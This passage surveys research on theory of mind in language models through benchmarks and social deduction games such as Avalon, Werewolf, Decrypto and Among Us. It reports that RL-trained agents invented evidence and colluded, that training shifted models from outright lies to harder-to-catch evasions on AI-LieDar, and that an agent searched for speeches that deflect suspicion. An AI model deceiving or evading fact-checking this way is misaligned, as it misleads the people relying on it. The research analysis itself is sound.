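One response is to test more kinds of reasoning. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has over 8,000 questions in two languages, covering 46 types of task and validated by 49 people. Results varied widely across the 22 models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Tong and colleagues raise the possibility that Moravec's paradox applies here. This is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks small children find easy can be hard for machines. If so, a model's success on a difficult question does not imply that it can answer easier ones, though a child's success usually would.

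Chung and colleagues also broke down their results by mental state, combining questions from several benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 79.5% of questions about emotions, 76.2% of those about goals, desires and intentions, 63.5% of those about beliefs, and 62.7% of those that required applying knowledge of a mental state. The questions came from different tests, so the gaps may partly reflect how hard each test was. GPT-3.5 again did implausibly well, scoring 66.9% on beliefs, higher than GPT-5.6 Luna.

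It is also unclear how much a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* argues that changes to a task affect reasoning models less, while Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models scored no higher than ordinary models on conversations with recorded intentions. Both could be right if reasoning mainly prevents mistakes on problems that a model can already solve. However, running the benchmarks on the newest reasoning models was too expensive for the robustness study, so that part of its analysis relies on another paper's results for slightly older models.

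### Questions about Avalon

*Avalon-ToM-Bench* (August 2026) applies the fixed-question method to Avalon. It tested 28 models on four tasks and found that they knew the rules far better than they could reason about the players' minds.

Live games test these abilities together. If a model playing Merlin gives away its role, it may have misjudged what the Assassin would conclude, or it may have forgotten that the Assassin gets a guess at the end. Asking about the rules separately tests the second explanation. The result suggests that ignorance of Avalon's rules is not the main reason models misread its players, and that adding more rulebooks to the training data would not solve the problem.

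Anyone who writes questions about a hidden-role game has to decide what counts as the right answer. Suppose Jack and Tom go on the first quest without Ruth, and it fails. According to the game's record, the answer to "Is Jack evil?" is yes. The answer to "Does Ruth know that Jack is evil?" is no. If evil players always sabotage, five evil pairs are still possible from Ruth's point of view, and Jack is in three of them, so she should think he is 60% likely to be evil. A test that accepts only the answer in the record would reward Ruth for overconfidence in this game and penalize her for it in the games where Tom was the saboteur.

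Asking for a probability avoids this. *Observer, Not Player* (2025), in which a model watches a game and does not play it, judges the model's forecasts with proper scoring rules. These are formulas that give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports her honest probability. One well-known example is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability that Jack is evil, and *o* is 1 if he is and 0 if he isn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 60%, someone who says 0.6 expects a score of 0.24, someone who says 0.5 expects 0.25, and someone who says she is certain expects 0.40.

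*Beyond Survival* (2025) judges models' answers against human strategies. In the first part, models answer questions on five dimensions of social ability by choosing the stance a player should take. In the second part, they decide how to vote and infer the other players' roles. About half of the models scored below 0.50, and the study reports clear gaps in deception and in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. This standard is closer to real play than an invented story, but it can count a sensible answer as wrong because two good players often vote differently on the same evidence.

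*InMind*, the study based on recorded human games, made such differences the subject of its test. Suppose Ruth and Tom, both Loyal Servants, have seen the same votes. Ruth might wait for a quest to fail, while Tom might accuse someone straight away to see how they react. Most fixed questions have the same answer for anybody in a given position, but Li and colleagues asked whether a model can learn how one particular person thinks. They criticise earlier tests for ignoring how reasoning develops over time and for not separating what a player does from the thinking behind it.

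Even the best model restored only about half of the names missing from the player's notes. Li and colleagues conclude that current models are weak at reasoning over time, adapting their strategy and matching an individual's way of thinking. Since one person wrote all the notes, the results can't show whether another player's style would be easier to capture. A model might also restore many of the names by working out whom any competent player would suspect, without learning anything about this particular player.

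### Decrypto

In the board game Decrypto, two teammates can see four secret words, numbered 1 to 4. Say the words are winter, piano, river and bread. One teammate, the encoder, draws a code such as 4-1-3 and gives a hint for each digit, perhaps "crust", "snow" and "bank". The other teammate and an opponent both try to work out the code from the hints. The opponent can't see the words but remembers the hints and codes from earlier rounds.

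"Crust" is a safe hint the first time, but if the encoder later uses "oven" and "flour" for the same word, the opponent will realise that word 4 is related to baking. Encoders therefore must consider two listeners who know different things, and a hint that is too obscure for the opponent may also be too obscure for the teammate. Everyone knows who is on which side, so the game tests whether players can reason about what others know, not whether they can infer others' roles.

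Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, chose the game Decrypto because it doesn't require skills such as navigating a map or doing arithmetic, so a failure is more likely to come from poor reasoning about the other players. They also had people play with models, which gave them a human comparison.

The models did worse than people on key measures of the game. They also did worse than simple programs based on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Such a program can match a hint to the secret word with the most similar numbers without representing what another player knows, so a good score in Decrypto does not require theory of mind.

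Lupu and colleagues therefore adapted two classic psychology experiments to the game to test three theory-of-mind abilities directly. The newest reasoning models did significantly worse on these tests than older models. Lupu and colleagues compare the failures to those of children under five, who tend to think that other people already know what they themselves have only just learned, and even that they knew it all along. An encoder in Decrypto would make the same mistake if she expected the opponent to understand a hint that makes sense only to someone who can see the secret words.

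### Stating a mental state and acting on it

Players in Avalon have to act on what others know, but seldom have to state it. Realising that Jack doesn't yet know she is Merlin helps Nora only if she then predicts how he will interpret her next speech. Gu and colleagues built *SimpleToM* to test this kind of prediction separately from recognising what someone knows. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout.

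The model answers three questions, each with two possible answers: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The story never uses a word like "sees" or "believes", so the model has to realise that nobody can see through a closed can. The second question requires using this fact to predict what Mary will do, and the third requires using it to judge what she did.

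Gu and colleagues started from ten everyday situations, including second-hand sales, locked phones and restaurant kitchens, and had language models write 3,600 stories. They kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators approved in every respect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 21 models they tested. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
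|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the character was unaware, but it predicted her behaviour no better than Claude 3 Opus, released more than a year earlier. Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing, so a model that scores 10% on the last question is consistently giving answers that blame Mary for something only the reader knows. People were more consistent across the three questions.

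The reasoning models did best on the last two questions, but more reasoning wasn't enough. When Gu and colleagues raised o1's reasoning effort, its score for predicting behaviour rose only from 58.8% to 60.2%. In one of their examples, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, lists the facts, assumes that the neighbour knows or suspects there is a snake, and predicts that he will alert animal control instead of offering to help her carry the box.

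The first column is hard to interpret because the main character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always no. A model that tends to answer no would seem to understand minds very well. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on that question and only 22.1% on behaviour, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1% and 32.9%. The right answer to the last question is always that the action was reasonable, so a model that tends to find fault would score lower there. Stories in which the character does know about the mould would expose both tendencies. These tendencies can't easily explain the whole gap in scores, though, because the behaviour question offers a choice between two actions rather than yes or no.

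A further experiment is better evidence that the models had the knowledge but did not use it. Gu and colleagues repeated each model's own answer about awareness before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for prediction and from 15.3% to 42.2% for judgement. Llama 3.1 405B improved just as much at prediction, but still judged only 25.8% of the actions correctly. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference.

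This fits the argument in *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), which divides theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether a situation calls for thinking about minds, and how deeply, and the second is drawing the correct inference. Most tests make the need obvious, with questions such as "Is Mary aware of the mould?", and so measure only the second step. In a game of Avalon, a player has to notice without being asked that somebody's ignorance matters.

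*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) found that correct beliefs did not guarantee a good result, and that models could also get good results without them. Its tasks involve housework or scheduling among people or agents who have different information. To find out where a model goes wrong, the researchers sometimes supplied the evidence it needed to infer a belief, and sometimes the belief itself. They then carried out the model's plan to see whether it worked. The study ran each of its 43 household set-ups and 90 calendar tasks only once per model configuration, so small differences between the models mean little.

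Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, looked for the gap in physical behaviour. They tested vision-language models, which process images as well as text, in a simulated room with two similar boxes. An agent called the subject knows which box contains a reward, but an agent called the participant doesn't. The subject has to help the participant find the reward in some trials and prevent this in others. Each trial lasts ten rounds, in which the agents can move, turn and change their facial expressions. They also talk every third round. At the end, the box nearer to the participant opens.

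The researchers also varied how the subject was supposed to reason. In half of the trials, it was to act on its own preferences without considering how the participant would interpret them, so a competitive subject should walk towards the reward and reveal it. In the other half, it was to consider the participant's beliefs, so a competitive subject should mislead the participant. The main score is the share of trials whose outcomes matched these predictions.

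None of the 11 vision-language models both sent clear signals and responded to them. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL moved and looked towards the reward quite consistently when cooperating, but the participant's choice was almost unrelated to those signals. Other models mostly chose the box on their preferred side, so their scores depended on where the reward was. Telling a model to consider the participant's beliefs did not reliably change what it did.

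Only PCM-LLM, which combines a language model with a hand-built module for theory of mind, succeeded. Yan and colleagues measured how closely the participant's choice followed the subject's movement and gaze on a scale from −1 to 1. With a competitive PCM-LLM subject, the figure was 0.90 when the subject ignored the participant's beliefs and −0.44 when it took them into account. They interpret the reversal as successful deception. However, the subject still moved and looked mostly towards the reward in the second case. The participant may therefore have chosen the empty box because it distrusted accurate signals, which would be deception only if the subject had counted on that distrust.

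This is weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action than *SimpleToM* provides, because all the reported measures concern behaviour and none of them measures whether a model had formed the right belief. A model might also fail because it is bad at steering a body through a simulated room. Yan and colleagues tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and had no human players for comparison.

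### Answering without playing

Fixed questions are useful for finding which part of a task is difficult for a model. Every model gets the same situation, so a weak teammate or an unusually talkative opponent can't affect the result. Fixed questions can also measure progress that doesn't show up in the results of whole games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), training on complete games of Avalon was unstable, but models clearly improved when trained on the narrower task of inferring each player's side from a transcript.

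However, a model that only answers questions can't look for evidence. In a live game, if Ruth suspects Jack, she can propose a team without him and watch how he votes, or accuse him and see who defends him. In a frozen game, she can only use what others happened to say. She also doesn't have to deal with the effects of her own words, such as Jack becoming more careful once he knows she suspects him.

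Some researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. If Paul always supports teams that include Jack, a model with literal theory of mind can predict Paul's next vote, while a model with functional theory of mind will also change the teams it proposes. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue for testing this in repeated games, where a model can learn from its past rounds with the same partner. They found significant deficiencies in how models adapted.

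The viewpoint a question is asked from may also affect how well models do. *SoMi-ToM*, a benchmark built from recordings of agents crafting objects together, asks some questions from a participant's viewpoint and others from an outside observer's. Models scored 40.1 percentage points below people on the participant questions and 26.4 points below on the observer questions. The two sets use different recordings and questions, so the difference is only weak evidence that the participant's viewpoint is harder.

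Tests can make the model a player again and still have a known answer. Rocca and colleagues have pairs of models with different information try to choose the same answer independently. Each model has to find a Schelling point, a choice that both would make because each expects the other to make it. Researchers can easily check whether the answers match, and neither model can succeed by commenting on the other as an observer.

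Mirakhor (2026) put fixed questions into live games of Among Us, a hidden-role game in which a few impostors hide among the crewmates. Models from 21 families had to state their beliefs at set points during meetings in more than 8,700 games. These beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that the models' stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right. Ratings based on wins reflected how well crewmates detected impostors but did not reflect at all how well impostors deceived, which the questions could measure.

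Such questions might also change the game they measure. In *SimpleToM*, repeating an answer about Mary's awareness greatly changed some models' predictions. Asking a crewmate whom she suspects could similarly remind her to act on the suspicion. Researchers could check this by running the same games with and without the questions.

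## Adding or training a step that infers intentions

Asking a model which players it suspects may change how it plays afterwards. This is a problem for researchers who only want to measure the model's beliefs, but others try to cause such a change. They have the model infer the other players' roles or aims before it acts, use a separate program to make that inference, or train the model on the games, and then test whether it wins more often.

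### What a careful player should believe

Suppose you are a Loyal Servant in five-player Avalon, and the other players are B, C, D and E. Two of them are evil, so there are six possible evil pairs: B–C, B–D, B–E, C–D, C–E and D–E.

B and C go on the first quest, and it fails. This rules out D–E as the evil pair and leaves five possible pairs. B is in three of them, so B is evil with probability 3/5. D is in two, so D is evil with probability 2/5.

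Then B defends D against an accusation. Bayes' rule shows how to use this evidence:

$$P(\text{pair}\mid\text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{pair})\,P(\text{pair})}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{pair})\,P(\text{pair})}$$

In words, you weight each pair by how likely B would be to defend D if that pair were evil, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Say B is twice as likely to defend D when the two are evil partners as in any other case. B–D gets a weight of 2 and the other four pairs get 1 each, for a total of 6. B's probability of being evil rises to 4/6 and D's to 3/6. Because there are always exactly two evil players, C drops from 3/5 to 3/6 and E from 2/5 to 2/6, although nobody mentioned them.

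A fair deal makes the six pairs equally likely at the start. Treating the five remaining pairs as equally likely after the quest is less secure, because it assumes that evil players always sabotage. If each evil player on a team instead played fail half the time, independently of the other, the quest would fail 75% of the time if B and C were both evil and 50% of the time if only one of them was. The probability that B is evil, given the failed quest, would then be 7/11, or about 64%.

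The factor of two is the hardest assumption to justify. The arithmetic is easy once you have chosen a factor, but choosing one requires judging why B spoke. B might speak up to keep a partner out of trouble, but if he expects the others to look for that, he may choose not to defend D. If evil partners defend each other only half as often as other players do, the same speech lowers the probabilities that B and D are evil to 5/9 and 1/3.

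### A Bayesian Avalon player

Some language models have struggled even with easy versions of this calculation. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five players, two of them evil. Alice and Bob's quest failed, and so did Carol and Dave's. Each team must have included exactly one evil player, so Eve, who went on neither quest, must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters missed this. In the example answer, every player had a 50% chance of being evil. Larger models solved the puzzle but struggled as games grew longer.

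Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built GRAIL, an Avalon player that leaves the calculation to a separate program. It always plays on the good side, in a six-player version with four good players, two evil players and no Merlin.

1. A neural network looks at the teams, votes and quest results, and estimates how likely each player is to be evil. It learned to do this from more than 100,000 games on two Avalon websites, without the conversations.
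2. A language model reads the chat and answers whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The program turns the answer into a starting probability slightly above 0.5, slightly below it or exactly 0.5. The adjustment grows as the game goes on. The researchers did not ask for a number because language models often handle numbers badly.
3. A factor graph, a diagram that links the unknown roles to the evidence and the rules, combines these estimates and enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil.
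4. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if it thinks every member is more likely good than evil. The language model then writes its messages from those beliefs.

Teams of GRAIL players using GPT-4.1 won 75% of their games, averaged over four kinds of opponent. Teams of the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini won 40%. With only 80 games per team, the four-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 could easily be luck. However, GRAIL generated an average of 184 tokens per round, compared with 2,176 for DeepSeek-R1.

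Rahimirad and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows the percentage of 40 games each version won with Llama 3.1 models of three sizes.

| Version | 405 billion parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAIL | 98 | 72 | 78 |
| Graph without evidence from the chat | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Beliefs from the chat alone | 42 | 18 | 2 |

Reading the chat added between 12 and 38 points, so the conversation contained useful evidence, but the language models could make little use of it without the graph. A player that relied on the largest Llama model for everything won only 10% of its games, fewer than a player using the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model tended to let evil players join the team when they asked.

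Three copies of GRAIL and one person then played against two evil human players. The people did not know that any of the other players were programs. GRAIL's side won 10 of 15 games, while a side with three copies of o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes on proposed teams were also more accurate than the human players' votes.

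Part of this success may come from GRAIL playing alongside copies of itself. Rahimirad and colleagues note that GRAIL players easily worked out each other's roles but had more difficulty with people. Three good players who recognise one another need to judge only the remaining three. The o4-mini teams had copies too, so the comparison is fair, but a GRAIL player with no copies on its team might do worse.

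GRAIL also infers roles without inferring intentions. Its network has learned how evil players tend to vote, but it does not represent what B hoped to achieve by a vote. Rahimirad and colleagues describe its reasoning as first-order and say that playing Merlin would require second-order reasoning.

### Putting the step in the prompt

A simpler approach is to tell a model to think about the other players before it speaks. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tested this on the good side in Werewolf. One added instruction told the players to state their beliefs about hidden roles, and another told them to plan how to affect someone's beliefs or actions. The table gives the percentage of games the good side won.

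| Model | Neither instruction | Infer roles | Plan influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14 | 18 | 16 | 19 |

Inferring roles helped every model, though two of them gained only one or two points. When Qwen3-4B planned how to influence other players without inferring their roles, its win rate fell by almost half. This may be because a villager who persuades the group to vote for the wrong person does more damage than one nobody listens to. These are small models, and even the best combination lost most of its games.

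Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, gave the inference step a formal definition. They started from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their version, Attributional NLI, has two stages. An agent first chooses the intention that best explains what it has observed, which philosophers call abduction. It then deduces what follows from the observations and the intention together:

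$$\mathcal{P}\cup\mathcal{H}^{*}\models\mathcal{C}$$

Here *P* stands for the observations, *H\** for the inferred intentions and *C* for the conclusion, and ⊨ means "logically entails". In their example, a company is about to be sold when its chief executive cancels the final meeting and says the company is considering all its options. The press reports talks with another bidder. The best explanation is that the company wants a bidding war, so the buyer should raise its offer slightly and set a deadline.

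The formal definition is too strict for the first stage, because it also requires the observations to entail the intention. If they did, an agent wouldn't need to look for the best explanation. The chief executive could have cancelled for some other reason, so the buyer has to act without being sure. The agents in the experiments more sensibly choose the explanation that seems most probable.

Quan and colleagues tested the idea in Undercover-V, a game for six players. Five players, the citizens, receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one sentence without repeating an earlier clue, and then everyone votes to eliminate someone. The citizens win as soon as they vote out the spy. The spy wins by surviving until only two players remain,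 or if the vote is tied three rounds in a row.

The rules forbid lying. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a false description could make the deduction stage worthless. The spy can still mislead the others. A spy who has "apple" and suspects that the others have "banana" can describe it as a sweet fruit, which is true of both. Quan and colleagues call this disguise without deception, but the spy wants the others to believe something false, as Mary did when she truthfully remarked on Valentino's illness.

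They compared three types of agent:

- The standard NLI agent goes straight from the descriptions and its own word to a clue or a vote.
- The Attributional NLI agent first estimates who the spy is, including whether it might be the spy itself. If it thinks it is a citizen, it describes its word plainly and votes for whoever doesn't fit. If it thinks it is the spy, it tries to blend in and votes for a citizen.
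- The neuro-symbolic agent does the same with help from Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks logical proofs. The prover tests whether each description is consistent with the agent's own word. The agent also guesses the other side's word and revises the guess after each elimination.

Besides counting wins, Quan and colleagues calculated an Attributional Score. For a single description *d*, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sim}(d,\text{citizens' word})}{\text{sim}(d,\text{spy's word})}\times \text{average sim}(d,\text{other players' descriptions})$$

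where "sim" measures how similar two texts are in meaning, using a written definition for each word. If a spy's clue has a similarity of 0.6 to the definition of "banana", 0.8 to that of "apple" and 0.7 on average to the other clues, the score is 0.75 × 0.7, or 0.525. The full calculation averages each factor over the rounds and gives later rounds more weight.

The score measures how well a player blends in, which is only indirectly related to understanding the other players. It doesn't check whether the agent's guesses about the others were right, so an agent that guessed wrong every time could still score well by giving vague clues. Quan and colleagues cite the match between high scores and wins as evidence that attribution matters, but a spy who blends in will naturally score higher and win more often.

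In games between different types of agent, the neuro-symbolic spies won 17.08% of the time on average, the Attributional NLI spies 13.75% and the standard spies 9.58%. The paper describes the neuro-symbolic result as a 24% improvement over Attributional NLI and a 78% improvement over standard NLI, which are relative gains equal to 3.3 and 7.5 percentage points. Random voting would let the spy win about a third of the time, so the citizens were finding all three types of spy fairly well.

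The design implies 240 games for each type of spy, so the averages would correspond to 41, 33 and 23 wins. A gap of eight wins is about what chance alone would produce, but a gap of 18 is harder to explain by chance. Each type of spy played against citizens of the other two types, so the standard spies faced the strongest citizens and the neuro-symbolic spies faced the weakest. The gains therefore combine better play as the spy with better play as a citizen.

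The experiments used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral Medium. Later reasoning models may already do something like the first stage unprompted, so adding it could help them less.

The "intentions" in Undercover-V are roles. A player receives the spy's word by chance and has not chosen anything, so working out who has it means inferring a role. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their game simplifies intention to which of two similar words best explains a player's clues.

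### Using the inference to avoid suspicion

The agents in *Bayesian Social Deduction* and Undercover-V mainly infer who the other players are. The agent in *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also infers what the other players think of it. It plays One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf with one night and one vote. A small neural network estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player, using the players' statements, facial expressions and tones of voice. The agent then searches through possible statements for the one that should make the others suspect it least, and a language model puts that statement into words.

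In 400 games with randomly mixed players, MultiMind won 49.8% of the time, and the four other agents won between 38% and 42%. As the werewolf, it won 70.9%. Against one simpler agent, its win rate rose from 51% to 66% when Zhang and colleagues let it try 500 possibilities before each statement instead of 200. Its lead was smaller in 80 games that each included one of eight volunteers. It won 42.2% of these, the best of the other agents won 40.6%, and the volunteers won 40.0%.

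MultiMind has the same goal whether it is a werewolf or a villager, and whether a statement is true does not affect its search. The agent estimates what other players believe, which is second-order reasoning, and uses the estimate to influence their beliefs, not to detect their deceptions.

### Training on the games

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The rules of a game determine who won, so winning can serve as the reward, but a win is a poor guide to whether any one decision was good. A villager may vote correctly and lose because the others didn't, or vote wrongly and still win.

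Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by rewarding parts of the conversation separately. They used a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. After every message, the program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. It trained "listening" with the loss

$$L = -\log p$$

where *p* is the probability that the crewmate gave to the true impostor. A crewmate who gives the impostor 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one who gives 80% has a loss of 0.22. For "speaking", a crewmate earned the change in the other players' beliefs. If a message raised three crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the reward was 0.4.

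The resulting crewmates won twice as often as ones trained only on the usual game rewards. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Without the listening loss, even a model that had already learned to spot impostors soon lost the ability and voted at random.

The crewmates also learned behaviours that Sarkar and colleagues did not want. They sometimes invented evidence, because the training rewarded messages that moved beliefs towards the right person, even if the messages were false. When the researchers trained all the crewmates together, some teams learned to stay silent and vote for whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. These teams won nearly every game at first, but an impostor who knew the custom could have beaten them by keeping quiet. The researchers prevented this by leaving one crewmate out of the training, so that it would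 not learn the team's customs.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, asked how far the result of a game could teach social skill on its own, and whether the skill would carry over to other games. They trained small Qwen3 models on three games. These were Werewolf, a version of Undercover with two spies, and Insider, in which one player secretly knows a word that the others are trying to discover. They kept back three more for testing:

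- The Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin's final guess
- Spyfall, in which a spy has to hide that he does not know a secret location
- Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that she does not know a secret word

In the first stage of training, the model imitated turns that stronger models took in games they won. In the second, it played as one player while fixed copies of the model from the first stage played its teammates and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The researchers ran each starting position eight times and reinforced what the model had done in the more successful attempts. Apart from a penalty for unreadable answers, the only reward was for winning.

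The table gives the percentage of games that Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, won against Gemma.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| After imitation | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 54.4 |

The strategy guide was the strongest prompting method tested. In the original version, from *Social Intelligence in Verifiable Games* (2026), a model plays against itself, reads the records of those games and writes advice for its own prompt. In this test, GPT-5 instead wrote the advice from records of Qwen3-4B's games. The guide added about 6 points on average over the six games, far less than training did.

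Imitation barely helped on the held-out games, so nearly all of the transfer came from reinforcement learning. The amount of transfer is uncertain, though. The 54.4% is the main run's best score on the held-out games. When He and colleagues repeated the run, the model reached 51.4% early on but fell to 38.1% by the point where the main run had peaked, slightly below its score after imitation. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%. A gain of about 6 points over imitation is therefore a better estimate than 15.

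Longer training also made the main run worse at new games. Its win rate rose to 85.6% on the trained games and fell to 44.7% on the new ones. As a spy in The Resistance, the model had won 52 of 60 games by playing a fail card on almost every mission. After the extra training, it played one on only 60% of missions and won 27 games.

Model size made little difference on the trained games, where models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters all finished with win rates between 80% and 83%. The gap was wider on games they had not trained on, where the smallest model won 36.7% and the largest won 55.6%. The trained models also gained in Elo, a rating of playing strength, across 17 games, mostly because of the hidden-role games.

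### Better readers or better teammates?

In He and colleagues' study, the good players' votes are the best evidence that the model got better at reading other players. In the held-out games, the share of these votes cast against an evil player rose from 47% after imitation to 64% after reinforcement learning. A random vote would be right 25% of the time in Chameleon and 33% in the first round of Spyfall. The good side's win rate also rose against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the model had never met in training.

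However, these votes are not independent judgements, because the trained model controlled every player on its side during the tests and had learned to make them vote together. In Werewolf, the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Seers more often announced what they had learned at night. Across the games, near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43% of all speeches.

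In one game the seer announced that Donald was a villager and added that Kathleen and Laura were suspiciously keen to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. All four voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Voting together is effective because it makes the village hard for two werewolves to beat, but only the seer needed to have inferred anything.

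*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* provides more direct evidence. It trained models to infer roles from transcripts, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. The gains were larger when the model inferred roles after the second and third quests than after the first. This suggests that the model learned to use evidence from the game, since learning a better answer format would probably not help most where there was more evidence.

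The same study also trained models on whether they won or lost, keeping each model in a single Avalon role. Only the Assassin improved steadily. Its result depends heavily on correctly inferring which player is Merlin. After training, its messages during the quests shrank to brief agreement, and it focused on the final guess. Training on wins and losses seems to teach a model to read other players when doing so decides the game. For Merlin, the Loyal Servants and the Minion, too many other things affect the result.

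*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* rewarded role inference and influence together. The good side in nine-player Werewolf then won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different opponents, although its F1 score for identifying hidden roles was only 0.52 to 0.64. Nobody could have scored close to 1, because some guesses came early, when there was little evidence. Still, a team that wins so often with such moderate accuracy must owe much of its success to acting together.

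Evil players' gains depended on the opponent. In He and colleagues' six games, the evil side's win rate against Gemma was 51.9% after imitation and later rose to 74.4%, but against Qwen3.8-27B it stayed at 37.5%. The model had apparently learned what fools Gemma. It told fewer known falsehoods and more often accused players it knew to be innocent. Such accusations are harder to disprove from the record of the game.

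A similar change appeared outside the games when He and colleagues tested the models on AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations after imitation to 31% after the longest training, while evasions and other partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. Checking the assistant's statements against the facts would therefore catch fewer of its deceptions.

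None of these training studies tested how well its models understood intentions before and after training, for example with the test by Shinoda and colleagues. One of them, by He and colleagues, labelled speeches that reasoned about what another player knew or intended, but only about six of the eight labels they checked were right. Without a reliable test, it is hard to tell whether a player understands why B defended D or has just learned to distrust anyone who defends a suspect.

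Other researchers have trained models on questions about minds instead of on games, with conflicting results. *TOM-RL* (2025) used 3,200 questions to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 84.5% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, ahead of GPT-4o. The improvement carried over to unseen datasets. Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, trained small models on several benchmarks, including FANToM, and found that they struggled to develop a general ability. Size may explain part of the disagreement, since the reasoning of models with 3 billion parameters or fewer broke down in *TOM-RL* too. The studies may also have differed in how closely their test questions resembled the training questions. He et al. summarise Sarangi and Salam's finding as a failure to transfer when the structure of the task changes, and He et al.'s own smallest model also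 gained least in that situation.

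## Tournaments between models

Researchers who train models on hidden-role games usually judge them by how often they win. Tournaments use the same measure to compare models from different companies, which play whole games against each other. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, argues that tournaments stay useful for longer than a fixed set of questions. A new model can always beat the current leader, whereas scores on fixed questions can't go above 100%, and a model can't memorise answers in advance when its opponents adapt to it. Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, an early tournament from Google, also argue that people don't need to label any answers, because the rules determine who won.

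It is hard to tell why a team won. Liu and colleagues tried to link winning at Avalon with intention scores, but their test was too weak to settle whether understanding other players contributed much to winning. The larger tournaments held since then don't measure that understanding separately.

### Blood on the Clocktower

For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. The evil players know each other. One is the Demon, who secretly kills a player each night, and the others are minions. Each day everybody votes on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins if the Demon survives while the good players die off.

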